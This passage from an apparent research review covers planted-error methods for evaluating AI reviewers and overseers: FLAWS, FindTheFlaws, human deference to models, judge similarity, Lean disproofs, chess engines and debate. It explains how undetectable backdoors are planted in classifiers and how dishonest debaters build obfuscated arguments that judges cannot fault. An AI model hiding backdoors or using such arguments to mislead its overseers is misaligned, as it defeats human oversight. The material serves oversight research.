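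Unlike Chen and colleagues, the team doesn't also complete each solution from the original passage for comparison. The inserter's reward depends only on the answer being wrong, so it could earn the same reward with a passage that is correct but confusing. This matters less for training a robust model than it would for an experiment that counts how many flaws are caught or missed.

At first the models almost never recovered, so they had little to learn from. Li and colleagues sample 64 completions at a time, and the model learns nothing from a group in which none recovers. The chance that at least one recovers is 1 − (1 − p)^64, where p is now the probability of recovery. For p = 1%, this is 47%. To make recovery more common, Li and colleagues show the model the original and altered passages side by side and have it write a correction of one to four sentences. They then train it to write that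 correction when it sees only the altered passage.

For the test, GPT-5 planted errors in solutions to school maths problems. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Training | Right answers on problems the model always solved without an error | Right answers on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% | 7–10% |
| Self-play without corrections | 34–44% | 20–34% |
| Self-play with corrections by GPT-5 | 53–67% | 27–46% |
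| Self-play with the model's own corrections | 96–99% | 79–86% |

The models also improved at reviewing other solutions. On the full set of a test where they must find and explain the first wrong step, their scores rose from 4.5–16.2% to 43.7–72.7%.

Models trained on errors planted by GPT-5 had recovery rates of 74% to 83% on the full set, slightly below the 79% to 86% they reached when trained on their own errors. This is surprising because GPT-5 also planted the test errors, which should have favoured the models trained on its errors. Recovery rates were far lower, at 23% to 40%, when the training errors came from an inserter that started out like the model but stopped learning. For training, the inserter's practice against the current model seems to have mattered more than its general ability.

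A solver that recovers this well would be almost useless under the 0% rule, since it would repair nearly every error at least once. Experimenters could instead look for a significant drop in the success rate. About 60 completions from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing for a drop would keep many errors that the solver sometimes repairs. It would also make the reworded controls more important, because confusing wording could easily cause a drop of that size.

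### Problems the solver can't solve alone

In SPC, the same solver writes the original solution and completes it, so the method can't be used on problems the solver never solves. Experimenters could instead have a stronger model write the solution. If the inserter then alters step 18 of a 20-step solution, a weaker solver might finish correctly from the original step 75% of the time, even if it would never have found the first 17 steps. The method can therefore work on problems somewhat too hard for the solver, but mostly for errors near the end of a solution. An error in the central idea usually comes earlier, when most of the work remains and the solver would fail with or without the error.

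This method can in principle go beyond human ability more easily, because with a strong enough solver the experimenters could confirm an error that no person would recognise even with an explanation. They would still need to know the right answer. For some problems they can get it by working backwards, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors of the product. Without the right answer, they may see that the two versions lead to different results, but not which version is wrong. A stronger solver will probably also repair more of the errors, so fewer would pass the 0% test.

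Much of the work people want AI systems to do doesn't end in a number. The conclusion of a proof is stated in advance, and a scientific paper can reach a true conclusion from a badly designed experiment. Somebody usually has to read such work to confirm a planted flaw in it.

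## Errors in papers confirmed by people who are shown the explanation

A person checking a scientific paper for a planted flaw can use the explanation given by the model that planted it, but may also accept a bad explanation because it sounds right.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models plant errors in machine-learning papers and had people check a sample. They started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. These papers had passed peer review, so they were less likely to contain serious errors of their own. The papers first appeared online after January 2025, so most of the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

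Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately inserted errors into papers. Each model listed a paper's main claims, altered one or more passages to undermine each claim, and explained what was now wrong. Each model was prompted to insert conceptual errors that a real author might make and that would ideally take graduate-level reasoning to notice. The errors had to be identifiable from the text alone.

This last requirement excludes a mislabelled dataset or a fault in the code that leaves no trace in the paper, though either can ruin a real study. Together with the request for graduate-level difficulty, it steers the inserter towards errors that people miss but recognise once someone explains them, which is the second of the four levels of verifiability.

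### What each filter removed

The next table follows the errors through the filters.

| Errors left after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserter writes the errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Model checks that they are valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Model judges whether they are hard to find | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Program locates the original passage in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Model tries to find them | 1,560 | 632 |
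| Program turns the altered paper into a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Team keeps one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

A fresh copy of the inserter carried out each of these steps. To check validity, it read the claim, the edit and the explanation, and rejected the roughly 0.5% of edits that announced the error or only pointed out a weakness the paper already had. It then kept only the errors it judged that a model reviewing the paper would find less than about 20% of the time. Gemini kept 84% of its errors at this step and GPT-5 kept 19%.

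Later, the fresh copy had to find the error itself. The team gave it the altered paper and told it that someone had tried to break a claim, but not which one. It could quote up to ten passages, and the team discarded the error if any of them matched it closely enough. This step removed about half of the errors each model had left (47% for Gemini and 53% for GPT-5), leaving 39% of Gemini's original errors and 7% of GPT-5's. Most of that difference comes from GPT-5's stricter judgement of what counts as hard, rather than from a better ability to find its own errors.

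An error passes this filter if the model misses it once, so many errors pass by luck. If the model's chance of finding an error were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across errors, a first attempt would find half of them and a second would find a third of the rest. The real figures are not far from this. In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of its own errors and Gemini found 23% of its own, although each had missed all of them before. The final scoring was more lenient, which explains some of these catches. Still, Xi and colleagues expected that repeating the filter would remove only a few more errors, and these rates suggest it would remove more than that.

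The filters also changed the mix of errors. GPT-5 classed 2,186 of its valid errors, or 24%, as implementation errors, such as a mismatch between the theory and the experiments. It rated only 96 of these as hard to find, and those 96 make up 6% of its final set. A reviewer's score on that set therefore mostly measures how well the reviewer finds other kinds of error.

### Why the filters favour changes that are not errors

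A model that looks for a flaw in a harmless edit has nothing to find, so the edit usually passes. Let h be the share of edits that are not errors before the filters, and s the share of real errors that pass. If every harmless edit passes, the share of harmless edits afterwards is

h / (h + (1 − h) × s).

| Harmless edits before the filters | Afterwards, if half of the real errors pass | Afterwards, if a tenth of the real errors pass |
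|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 3% | 6% | 24% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |

These numbers are invented, but GPT-5's filters together let through only about 7% of its edits, so the last column is the relevant one for a model that filters so strictly. Even if a model's validity check misses only a few harmless edits in a hundred, a quarter of the final set could be harmless. A stricter filter for difficulty makes the experiment depend more on whoever checks the errors that pass it.

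### A formula in a paper about colluding reviewers

One of the errors that passed every filter is in a paper about reviewers who bid for one another's papers so that they can review them favourably. The conference assigns papers by a score that combines the reviewer's bid with the match between the paper's text and the reviewer's own work. The original formula is

score = ½ × T × 2^B,

where T is the text match, between 0 and 1, and B is 1 if the reviewer bid for the paper and 0 otherwise. A bid therefore doubles the score. Gemini changed the formula to

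score = ½ × T + 0.1 × B.

According to the explanation, a bid now has too little influence for colluders to get up to 30% of the papers they want, contrary to the paper's claim.

The first half of this explanation, that bids have become weaker, is easy to confirm. For a paper with T = 0.52, the average in one of the datasets, a bid in the original formula raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52, which is more than any paper without a bid can reach. In the altered formula, the bid raises the score only to 0.36, and a paper without a bid scores higher if its T is above 0.72. Checking whether bids are now too weak for colluders to get 30% of the papers would require running the simulation again, because the result depends on all the other bids and scores.

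The experimenters know that the altered formula misdescribes the study because they have the original paper, which a reader of the altered version hasn't seen. The new formula is a reasonable way to score papers. Its only visible faults are that the reported results look surprisingly good for such a small bonus and that the text attributes the formula to a conference that used a different one. A person who confirms this error is mostly accepting Gemini's argument about what the simulation would show.

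If the study's code is available, a reader can compare it with the text. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects discrepancies between papers and their code from GitHub issues and reproducibility studies, and adds synthetic ones. For an altered formula, the code would provide evidence independent of the inserter's argument, but a mismatch alone wouldn't show that the paper's claim is wrong.

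### What people accepted

Xi and colleagues had people check 118 planted errors, one by Gemini and one by GPT-5 in each of 59 papers. The checkers judged 53 of Gemini's errors valid (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%). The rejected edits restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out a limitation that was already implicit in the paper. The model's validity check should have removed edits of the last kind.

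With samples this small, the true share of invalid errors could plausibly be 5% to 20% for Gemini and 1% to 12% for GPT-5. If the sample is representative, about 55 of the 713 errors in the final set are invalid. They hardly affect the scores. GPT-5, the best reviewer, caught 39.1% of the 713, and leaving out the invalid ones would raise this to at most about 42%. But they could make up as much as 13% of the errors that GPT-5 missed, and they probably make up a larger share of those that every model missed, which are the first candidates for stand-ins for superhuman errors.

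The team checked a random 29 of the 59 papers in more detail. Two of a group of three graduate-level machine-learning researchers judged each error independently. They agreed on validity every time, accepting all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT-5's. All six of Gemini's invalid errors must therefore be in the other 30 papers. If people had applied the same standard to all 59 papers, such a split would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so they may have been stricter with one group of papers than with the other.

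Only one GPT-5 error in the 29 papers was rejected, because a reader couldn't identify it from the paper alone. It may still have been a real error. If so, this is a small instance of the verification selection effect, since the rule that errors must be identifiable from the text excluded a real one.

Xi and colleagues don't say whether the annotators read the inserter's explanation. If the annotators did, their perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both members of a pair may have found the same bad argument convincing.

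### How the models scored as reviewers

Each reviewing model received the altered paper as a PDF, with no hint that anyone had tampered with it. The model had to quote up to ten passages containing the most serious errors, starting with the worst. The team limited their length so that a model couldn't succeed by quoting most of the paper.

A program then compared each quoted passage with the answer key, using

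similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one passage into the other) / (words in the longer passage).

For example, two 40-word passages that differ in 15 words have a similarity of 62.5%. The program also compares parts of passages, so a reviewer who quotes only one of the altered sentences can still get credit. The reviewer is counted as catching the error if the similarity is above 50%, or if the model that planted the error judges that the two passages are the same. This procedure's results matched the human annotators' judgments in 246 of the 253 cases in which the annotators agreed with each other.

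The reviewer gets credit for quoting the right passage even if its explanation is wrong. The CriticGPT study was stricter, since a critique had to describe the bug. The answer key also includes passages that the inserter didn't edit but marked as wrong because of the edit. In the paper about colluding reviewers, these include several sentences that report the 30% result, so a model that objected to the main finding for an unrelated reason could have gotten credit. Experimenters could estimate how often this happens by also running each model on the original papers and scoring its lists against the same answer key.

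| Reviewer | Caught with the first passage | Caught within three | Caught within ten | Within ten, Gemini's errors | Within ten, GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 23.4% | 13.6% |

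GPT-5's lead within ten passages is partly due to its long lists. GPT-5 and DeepSeek usually quoted nine passages, while Gemini usually quoted four. Within three passages, GPT-5 was only 3.5 percentage points ahead of Gemini. All five models date from 2025, so the scores are poor evidence of how well current models would do.

Every reviewer caught fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. GPT-5 may plant subtler errors, or it may have discarded more of the easy ones. Xi and colleagues mention both explanations, and the filter counts make the second very plausible.

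A smaller test on 100 computer science papers from outside machine learning gave similar results. GPT-5 was again the best reviewer, catching 46.3% of the errors within ten passages. Two experts checked 24 of the errors and disagreed about one.

### Experts as annotators

People checked about one in six of the errors in FLAWS. *FindTheFlaws* relies much more on people. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long answers, some correct and some flawed, and recorded what was wrong with the flawed ones.

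| Dataset | Where the errors come from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (maths, science and finance) | GPT-4 planted an error in a solution written by an expert | The researchers |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4 made mistakes on exam questions | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three experts per sentence |
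| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts revised most of them | Experts, most with a relevant PhD |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 planted bugs in working programs | Tests, then two programmers per program |

For the science dataset, Recchia and colleagues asked experts for errors that would fool non-experts even if they could search the internet. The experts changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts and accepted the other 33 unchanged. Someone who has rewritten a flaw understands it, so the flaw is almost certainly real. But this limits the dataset to flaws that people can devise, and using models to insert flaws was supposed to remove that limit.

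Expert checking also excludes many examples. In the dataset on maths, science and finance, the researchers began with 187 solutions and kept 95. Some of the rest had faults in the original data or too little detail to verify, and in others GPT-4 hadn't planted a reasonable error. In CELS, an error counted only if at least two experts objected to the same sentence. For 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%), only one expert objected, and the team left these out of its tests. Some of them may contain errors that only the better-informed expert noticed.

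The medical questions were harder still. Each clinician matched the official answer on only 51% to 59% of them, even though they spent a median of 29 minutes per question and could search online. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician matched it. The team excluded these from its main results because it couldn't tell whether the question was hard, the official answer was wrong, or British practice differed from American practice. If 29 minutes is typical, having two clinicians answer every question took roughly 300 hours.

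Even experts who agree that an answer is flawed may disagree about what the flaw is. Recchia and colleagues had other experts review some of the answers and compared their descriptions of the errors with the recorded ones. The descriptions matched for 87% of the flawed sentences in Lojban but only 34% of the flawed medical answers. For the science dataset, which had no such human comparison, they gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to name the first error. It named the recorded one 74% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't name the recorded error may therefore have described the same problem differently or found another real problem.

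### When the explanation persuades

Clinicians' expectations of GPT-4 may also have affected their answers in the medical dataset. They could read the model's answer while they worked, and after the first 149 questions the researchers told them that it did badly on this set. The clinician who answered all the questions agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it, while this clinician's agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The nine clinicians who shared the second review of the questions showed no significant change. This is only weak evidence that some experts defer to a model until they are given a reason not to, because the questions before and after the warning were different.

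Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this deference directly. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, however, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The reanalysis suggests that some of the apparent success of this oversight came simply from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

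This strategy works less well with stronger models. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 30% + 70% × 70% = 79% right, nine points more than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, they get 96.5%, only 1.5 points more. The person never detects an error by examining the model's argument, so they add nothing on questions they can't already answer.

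In a new experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, law and Lojban. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, which is less than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its direct answer. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

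Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong. The team hadn't planned the last comparison, so it needs repeating.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, researching each one online for around 20 minutes. They had a written answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and half of them also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), notes that these results concern only the simple methods tested and imply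 little about scalable oversight in general.

These people were not experts confirming planted flaws, and an annotator in FLAWS could compare the edited passage with the original. But the annotator had an even stronger reason to defer. If more than 90% of the inserter's errors are valid, an annotator who accepts every explanation without thinking will be right more than 90% of the time.

Experimenters can test for this with sham errors, which are harmless edits accompanied by convincing explanations of why they are wrong. Let t be the share of real errors that annotators accept, f the share of sham errors they accept, and v the share of planted errors that are truly valid. The share they accept overall is

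A = v × t + (1 − v) × f,

and therefore

v = (A − f) / (t − f).

In FLAWS, annotators accepted 110 of 118 errors, so the acceptance rate A is 93%. The table assumes that they accept 98% of real errors and shows what v would be for different values of f. Nobody has measured f for these annotators.

| Sham errors that annotators accept | Planted errors that are truly valid |
|---|---|
| 20% | 94% |
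| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 40% |

The 93% acceptance rate is reassuring unless annotators also accept most sham errors. They probably don't when the errors are at graduate level. But the rate at which they accept sham errors should rise as the errors become harder to follow, because an annotator who can't follow an argument can't see what is wrong with it. The overall acceptance rate could then stay at 93% while the share of valid errors fell.

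Annotators could also see the original and the edited passage in random order and decide which one is wrong before they read any explanation. If they choose correctly and give the right reason, the explanation can't have swayed them. This would not work for errors that people recognise only with help, but a second model could argue that those edits are harmless, so the annotator reads both sides, as in the first of the two experiments.

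### A second model as the judge

The easiest way to confirm a flaw is to trust the inserter. The benchmark Cheddar Bench does this by using the inserter's own list of flaws as the answer key, so the key contains any mistakes the inserter makes about its own work. In FLAWS, such a key would have included the eight errors that people rejected.

Asking a fresh copy of the same model is only slightly better. The copy doesn't remember planting the flaw, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge. In FLAWS, fresh copies rejected 66 of 13,179 edits as invalid (0.5%), and people then rejected 8 of the 118 they checked (7%). The copies clearly missed some invalid edits, though the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the filters for difficulty were applied between the two checks and would have raised the share of harmless edits.

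A different model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that capable models are too similar for this to work well. Its data include about 8,700 observations of Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, judging each of dozens of other models.

How often two models agree is a misleading measure of their similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions anyway. A standard remedy is to subtract the agreement one would expect by chance:

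κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose that an inserter and a judge each assess 90% of edits correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of edits and both are wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82% and κ is 0. If they actually agree on 94% of edits, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, and both are wrong on 7%. The judge then corrects only three in ten of the inserter's mistakes, rather than the nine in ten it would correct if their mistakes were independent, although its accuracy is the same in both cases.

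Adding judges doesn't solve the problem if they all share a misconception, perhaps one learned from the same textbooks or websites. Experimenters can measure κ on edits whose status they already know, such as sham errors and errors confirmed by experts. But for errors that no person can assess, they would have to assume that the models are no more alike than on easier ones. That assumption is doubtful, because models may well use the same plausible but wrong argument when a question is too hard for them. A formal proof that a flaw is real would avoid the problem, because a simple program can check it without relying on any model's judgment.

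## Flaws that can be proved real although reviewers cannot find them

A flaw can be too hard for any practical reviewer to find and still be easy to confirm, if whoever inserted it holds evidence that nobody else can work out. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. If a paper claims that the product has no factor in a certain range, whoever chose the primes may be able to refute the claim with one division, while a reviewer could search for centuries without finding a factor.

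### Backdoors that need a secret key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it in a similar way. The difficulty of a mathematical problem keeps the backdoor hidden, whereas hiding one in the Backdoor Code game relies only on the inserter's skill.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as a slightly different loan amount. It could then charge applicants to tell them what to change.

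Formally, the company uses two procedures. The first trains a classifier h and also produces a secret key. The second takes the key and any input x, and returns a very similar input x′ for which

h(x′) ≠ h(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. The advantage of a test is

| Pr(it flags a backdoored classifier) − Pr(it flags an honest classifier) |.

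A test that flags 30% of both kinds has an advantage of zero. The definition covers every test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, n, and requires the test's advantage to shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² and so on for every fixed power of n. Someone with unlimited time could still try every possible key.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems, which differ in what the tester may look at.

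| | First theorem | Second theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions (lattices) are hard |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a particular method |
| What the tester may do | Run the classifier on chosen inputs | Also read its complete description |

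Nobody has proved either assumption, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. In the first case, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The first theorem doesn't cover people who read the classifier's code, so they might still notice that it contains a backdoor.

The company, which holds the key, can prove that the backdoor is real. The bank picks an application that the classifier rejects, the company alters it slightly, and the bank runs the classifier again and sees that it now approves the loan. The bank doesn't have to trust the company or understand the mathematics, and the company can use the key to produce as many altered applications as anyone asks for. This flaw is superhuman only in the weak sense, because the bank can recognise the error once it sees the two applications.

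Demonstrating the flaw, however, can make it unusable in later tests. With the backdoor of the second theorem, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out how to alter every other input. The first theorem rules this out for its own backdoor, so experimenters could show reviewers some examples and still test them on new ones.

The second backdoor has a more serious problem. Many ordinary classifiers also change their answer after a tiny, well-chosen alteration to the input, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that outsiders without the key can find alterations that are at least as effective. Reviewers therefore can't tell whether anyone planted a backdoor, but they can find errors like those it causes, so the backdoor is a poor example of a flaw that no reviewer can find.

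Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor does give the key holder an advantage. It makes two different inputs produce unusually similar outputs. The trainer can publish a short proof that anyone can check by running the model on two inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly produce such a proof. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than chance at telling backdoored models from honestly trained ones.

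Honestly trained models of this type must therefore nearly always contain such pairs of inputs too. Otherwise, a tester with unlimited computing power could search for the pairs and tell these models from those with a planted flaw. The inserter mainly arranges to know where a flaw is, and hardly adds one. This is perhaps the closest thing in mathematics to a natural error that exists but that nobody can find.

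The result covers deep networks, but only those with a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range. None of these theorems is about subtle mistakes in code or scientific papers.

A user may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the results can do this if the user knows roughly how large the inserter's alterations are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that backdoors can be removed without being found under certain assumptions about the correct answers.

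Undetectable backdoors are little use for comparing reviewers, because no reviewer should do better than chance at detecting them. Experimenters could instead use them as a control. If a reviewer can tell backdoored models from honest ones, the experimenters have probably left a clue, such as a file date, because otherwise the reviewer would have had to break the cryptography.

### Formal proofs that nobody has to follow

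A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules. The proof has to be in a formal language, and Lean is a widely used system of this kind. Suppose that a theorem holds for every object that meets three conditions, and that an inserter makes it false by deleting one of them. The inserter can then supply a formal proof that

some object meets the two remaining conditions but lacks the property in the theorem.

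If Lean accepts this proof, the altered theorem is false, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. Experimenters can therefore confirm an error that is superhuman in the strong sense.

Experts can believe a false statement for a long time. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problem of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions an AI-generated disproof, from May 2026, of his conjecture about the answer.

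A formal disproof can confirm a flaw only if the statement is false, though. If a proof of a true theorem skips a necessary step, there is nothing to disprove. Experimenters could still confirm the flaw with a counterexample if the proof relied on a false general rule, but a human would have to judge a gap in the argument.

People also have to check that the formal statement means what the paper meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a paper about integers uses the identity

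(a − b) + b = a.

Suppose a paper states that (a − b) + b = a. If someone carelessly translates this into a statement about natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid disproof of the translation, even though the paper is right. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so with a = 3 and b = 5 the left-hand side is 0 + 5 = 5 instead of 3.

An inserter that writes both the formal statement and its disproof could make this mistake by accident or exploit it. Experimenters would be safer starting with a theorem that someone else has already formalised and proved in Lean. The inserter would change a condition in the formal statement, and people would check only that the change matches the one in the paper. They would have to understand the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, although the definitions behind it can be long in advanced mathematics.

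### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

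Many of the results come with a Lean proof that anyone can recheck. For these, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the formal statement matches the claim. OpenAI acknowledges that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Somebody has to read the argument to check those. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

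Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results were formalised. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of 372. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but that figure doesn't estimate the share that are faulty, because some revisions only clarified conditions and it excludes any errors that nobody had yet noticed or that no mathematician could recognise.

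The formalised results could be good material for planted flaws because experimenters can be confident that the original theorems are true. But the written argument may still differ from the Lean proof. OpenAI says that for ten earlier results it published in August 2026, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model then formalised the arguments (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A misunderstanding by the model could have affected both versions.

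A paper can also have flaws that a formal proof in Lean can't confirm. For example, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of those ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Chess moves that look good to experts

Chess engines have been stronger than the best people for about two decades, so experimenters could use them to plant mistakes by replacing a good move with a worse one that strong players approve of. They would then have an engine search further ahead to confirm that the move is a mistake. If the engine finds a forced checkmate in six moves, the players can follow it and will agree, but if it finds only a small disadvantage thirty moves later, they may have to trust the engine's evaluation.

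For chess positions with at most seven pieces, computers have worked out perfect play for both sides, and some wins take more than 500 moves. A move that throws away such a win is a proven mistake, but a grandmaster may be unable to see why, even when shown the full sequence of moves.

In other positions, an engine's evaluation is only evidence. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested how often the engine Leela Chess Zero contradicted itself. They chose pairs of positions that should have the same value and compared Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The checks required Leela to give roughly the same evaluation

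- after rotating or reflecting a board without pawns;
- after playing the move that Leela itself recommended;
- after playing the only legal move;
- after swapping the positions of White and Black.

The table gives the share of tests in which the evaluations differed by more than the stated amount.

| Check | Tests | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
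| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Only 0.03% of the 400,000 positions produced large contradictions, but that is still about 120 positions. In one from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0% because White could now checkmate.

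Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. These figures describe one engine in 2023, and current engines may do better. But they are a reason not to treat a deeper search as proof, especially when the mistakes experimenters want are as rare as sabotage was in the Gemini tests, because a few false alarms then matter a lot. Experimenters could reduce false alarms by requiring several different engines to agree and checking that the verdict holds as the search gets deeper.

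Consistency checks could also confirm errors in fields where nobody knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues used them on forecasts and legal judgements as well. The checks miss any error that a model repeats consistently, such as misjudging a chess position and its mirror image in the same way. When two evaluations conflict, at least one must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the conflict alone.

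### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

Long arguments can have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before a human judge, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

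They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. A quick test proves that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, and argues as follows:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false. If the honest debater could always tell which, they could find the smaller factor, which is below 2¹⁰²⁴, by halving the range about 1,024 times. Nobody knows how to do that, so the honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere.

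If an argument has a million steps and one is false, a judge who checks a thousand at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks is correct and the opponent may still insist that there is an error elsewhere.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard, so failing to find them means little. The physics arguments had no such obvious weakness. The dishonest debater built them by repeatedly picking a claim that would support the wrong answer and had about an even chance of being false. With ten such independent claims, the chance that all are true is 1 in 1,024, but the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

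Experimenters can't use such an argument in the ordinary way, because the inserter doesn't know where the flaw is and there is no short witness for any particular step. They may still know the conclusion is false. In the factoring example, they could get a complete answer key by choosing the primes themselves, but nobody has a similar method for arguments about physics in general.

### Debates in which nobody has to find the flaw

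*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic doesn't have to name the false step. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of them, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides it further. A person judges the last claim. Alice gains points if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's errors, including inconsistencies between his estimates in successive rounds.

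Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little from an error she can't locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. Their bound on how much more he needs depends on q, the number of claims she makes in each round. It contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten.

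An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its claims seldom change the conclusion. For a number ρ, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most ε.

For example, Alice says that most studies support a drug, and that two-thirds of them do. If she is lying about the majority, at least one-sixth of all studies must be among those she has misdescribed. Bob can pick one of her supporting studies at random and catch her with a probability of at least

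(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4,

and ρ is 4. If she says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single false description could change the result, and ρ is 50. If her argument consists of 99 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 99.

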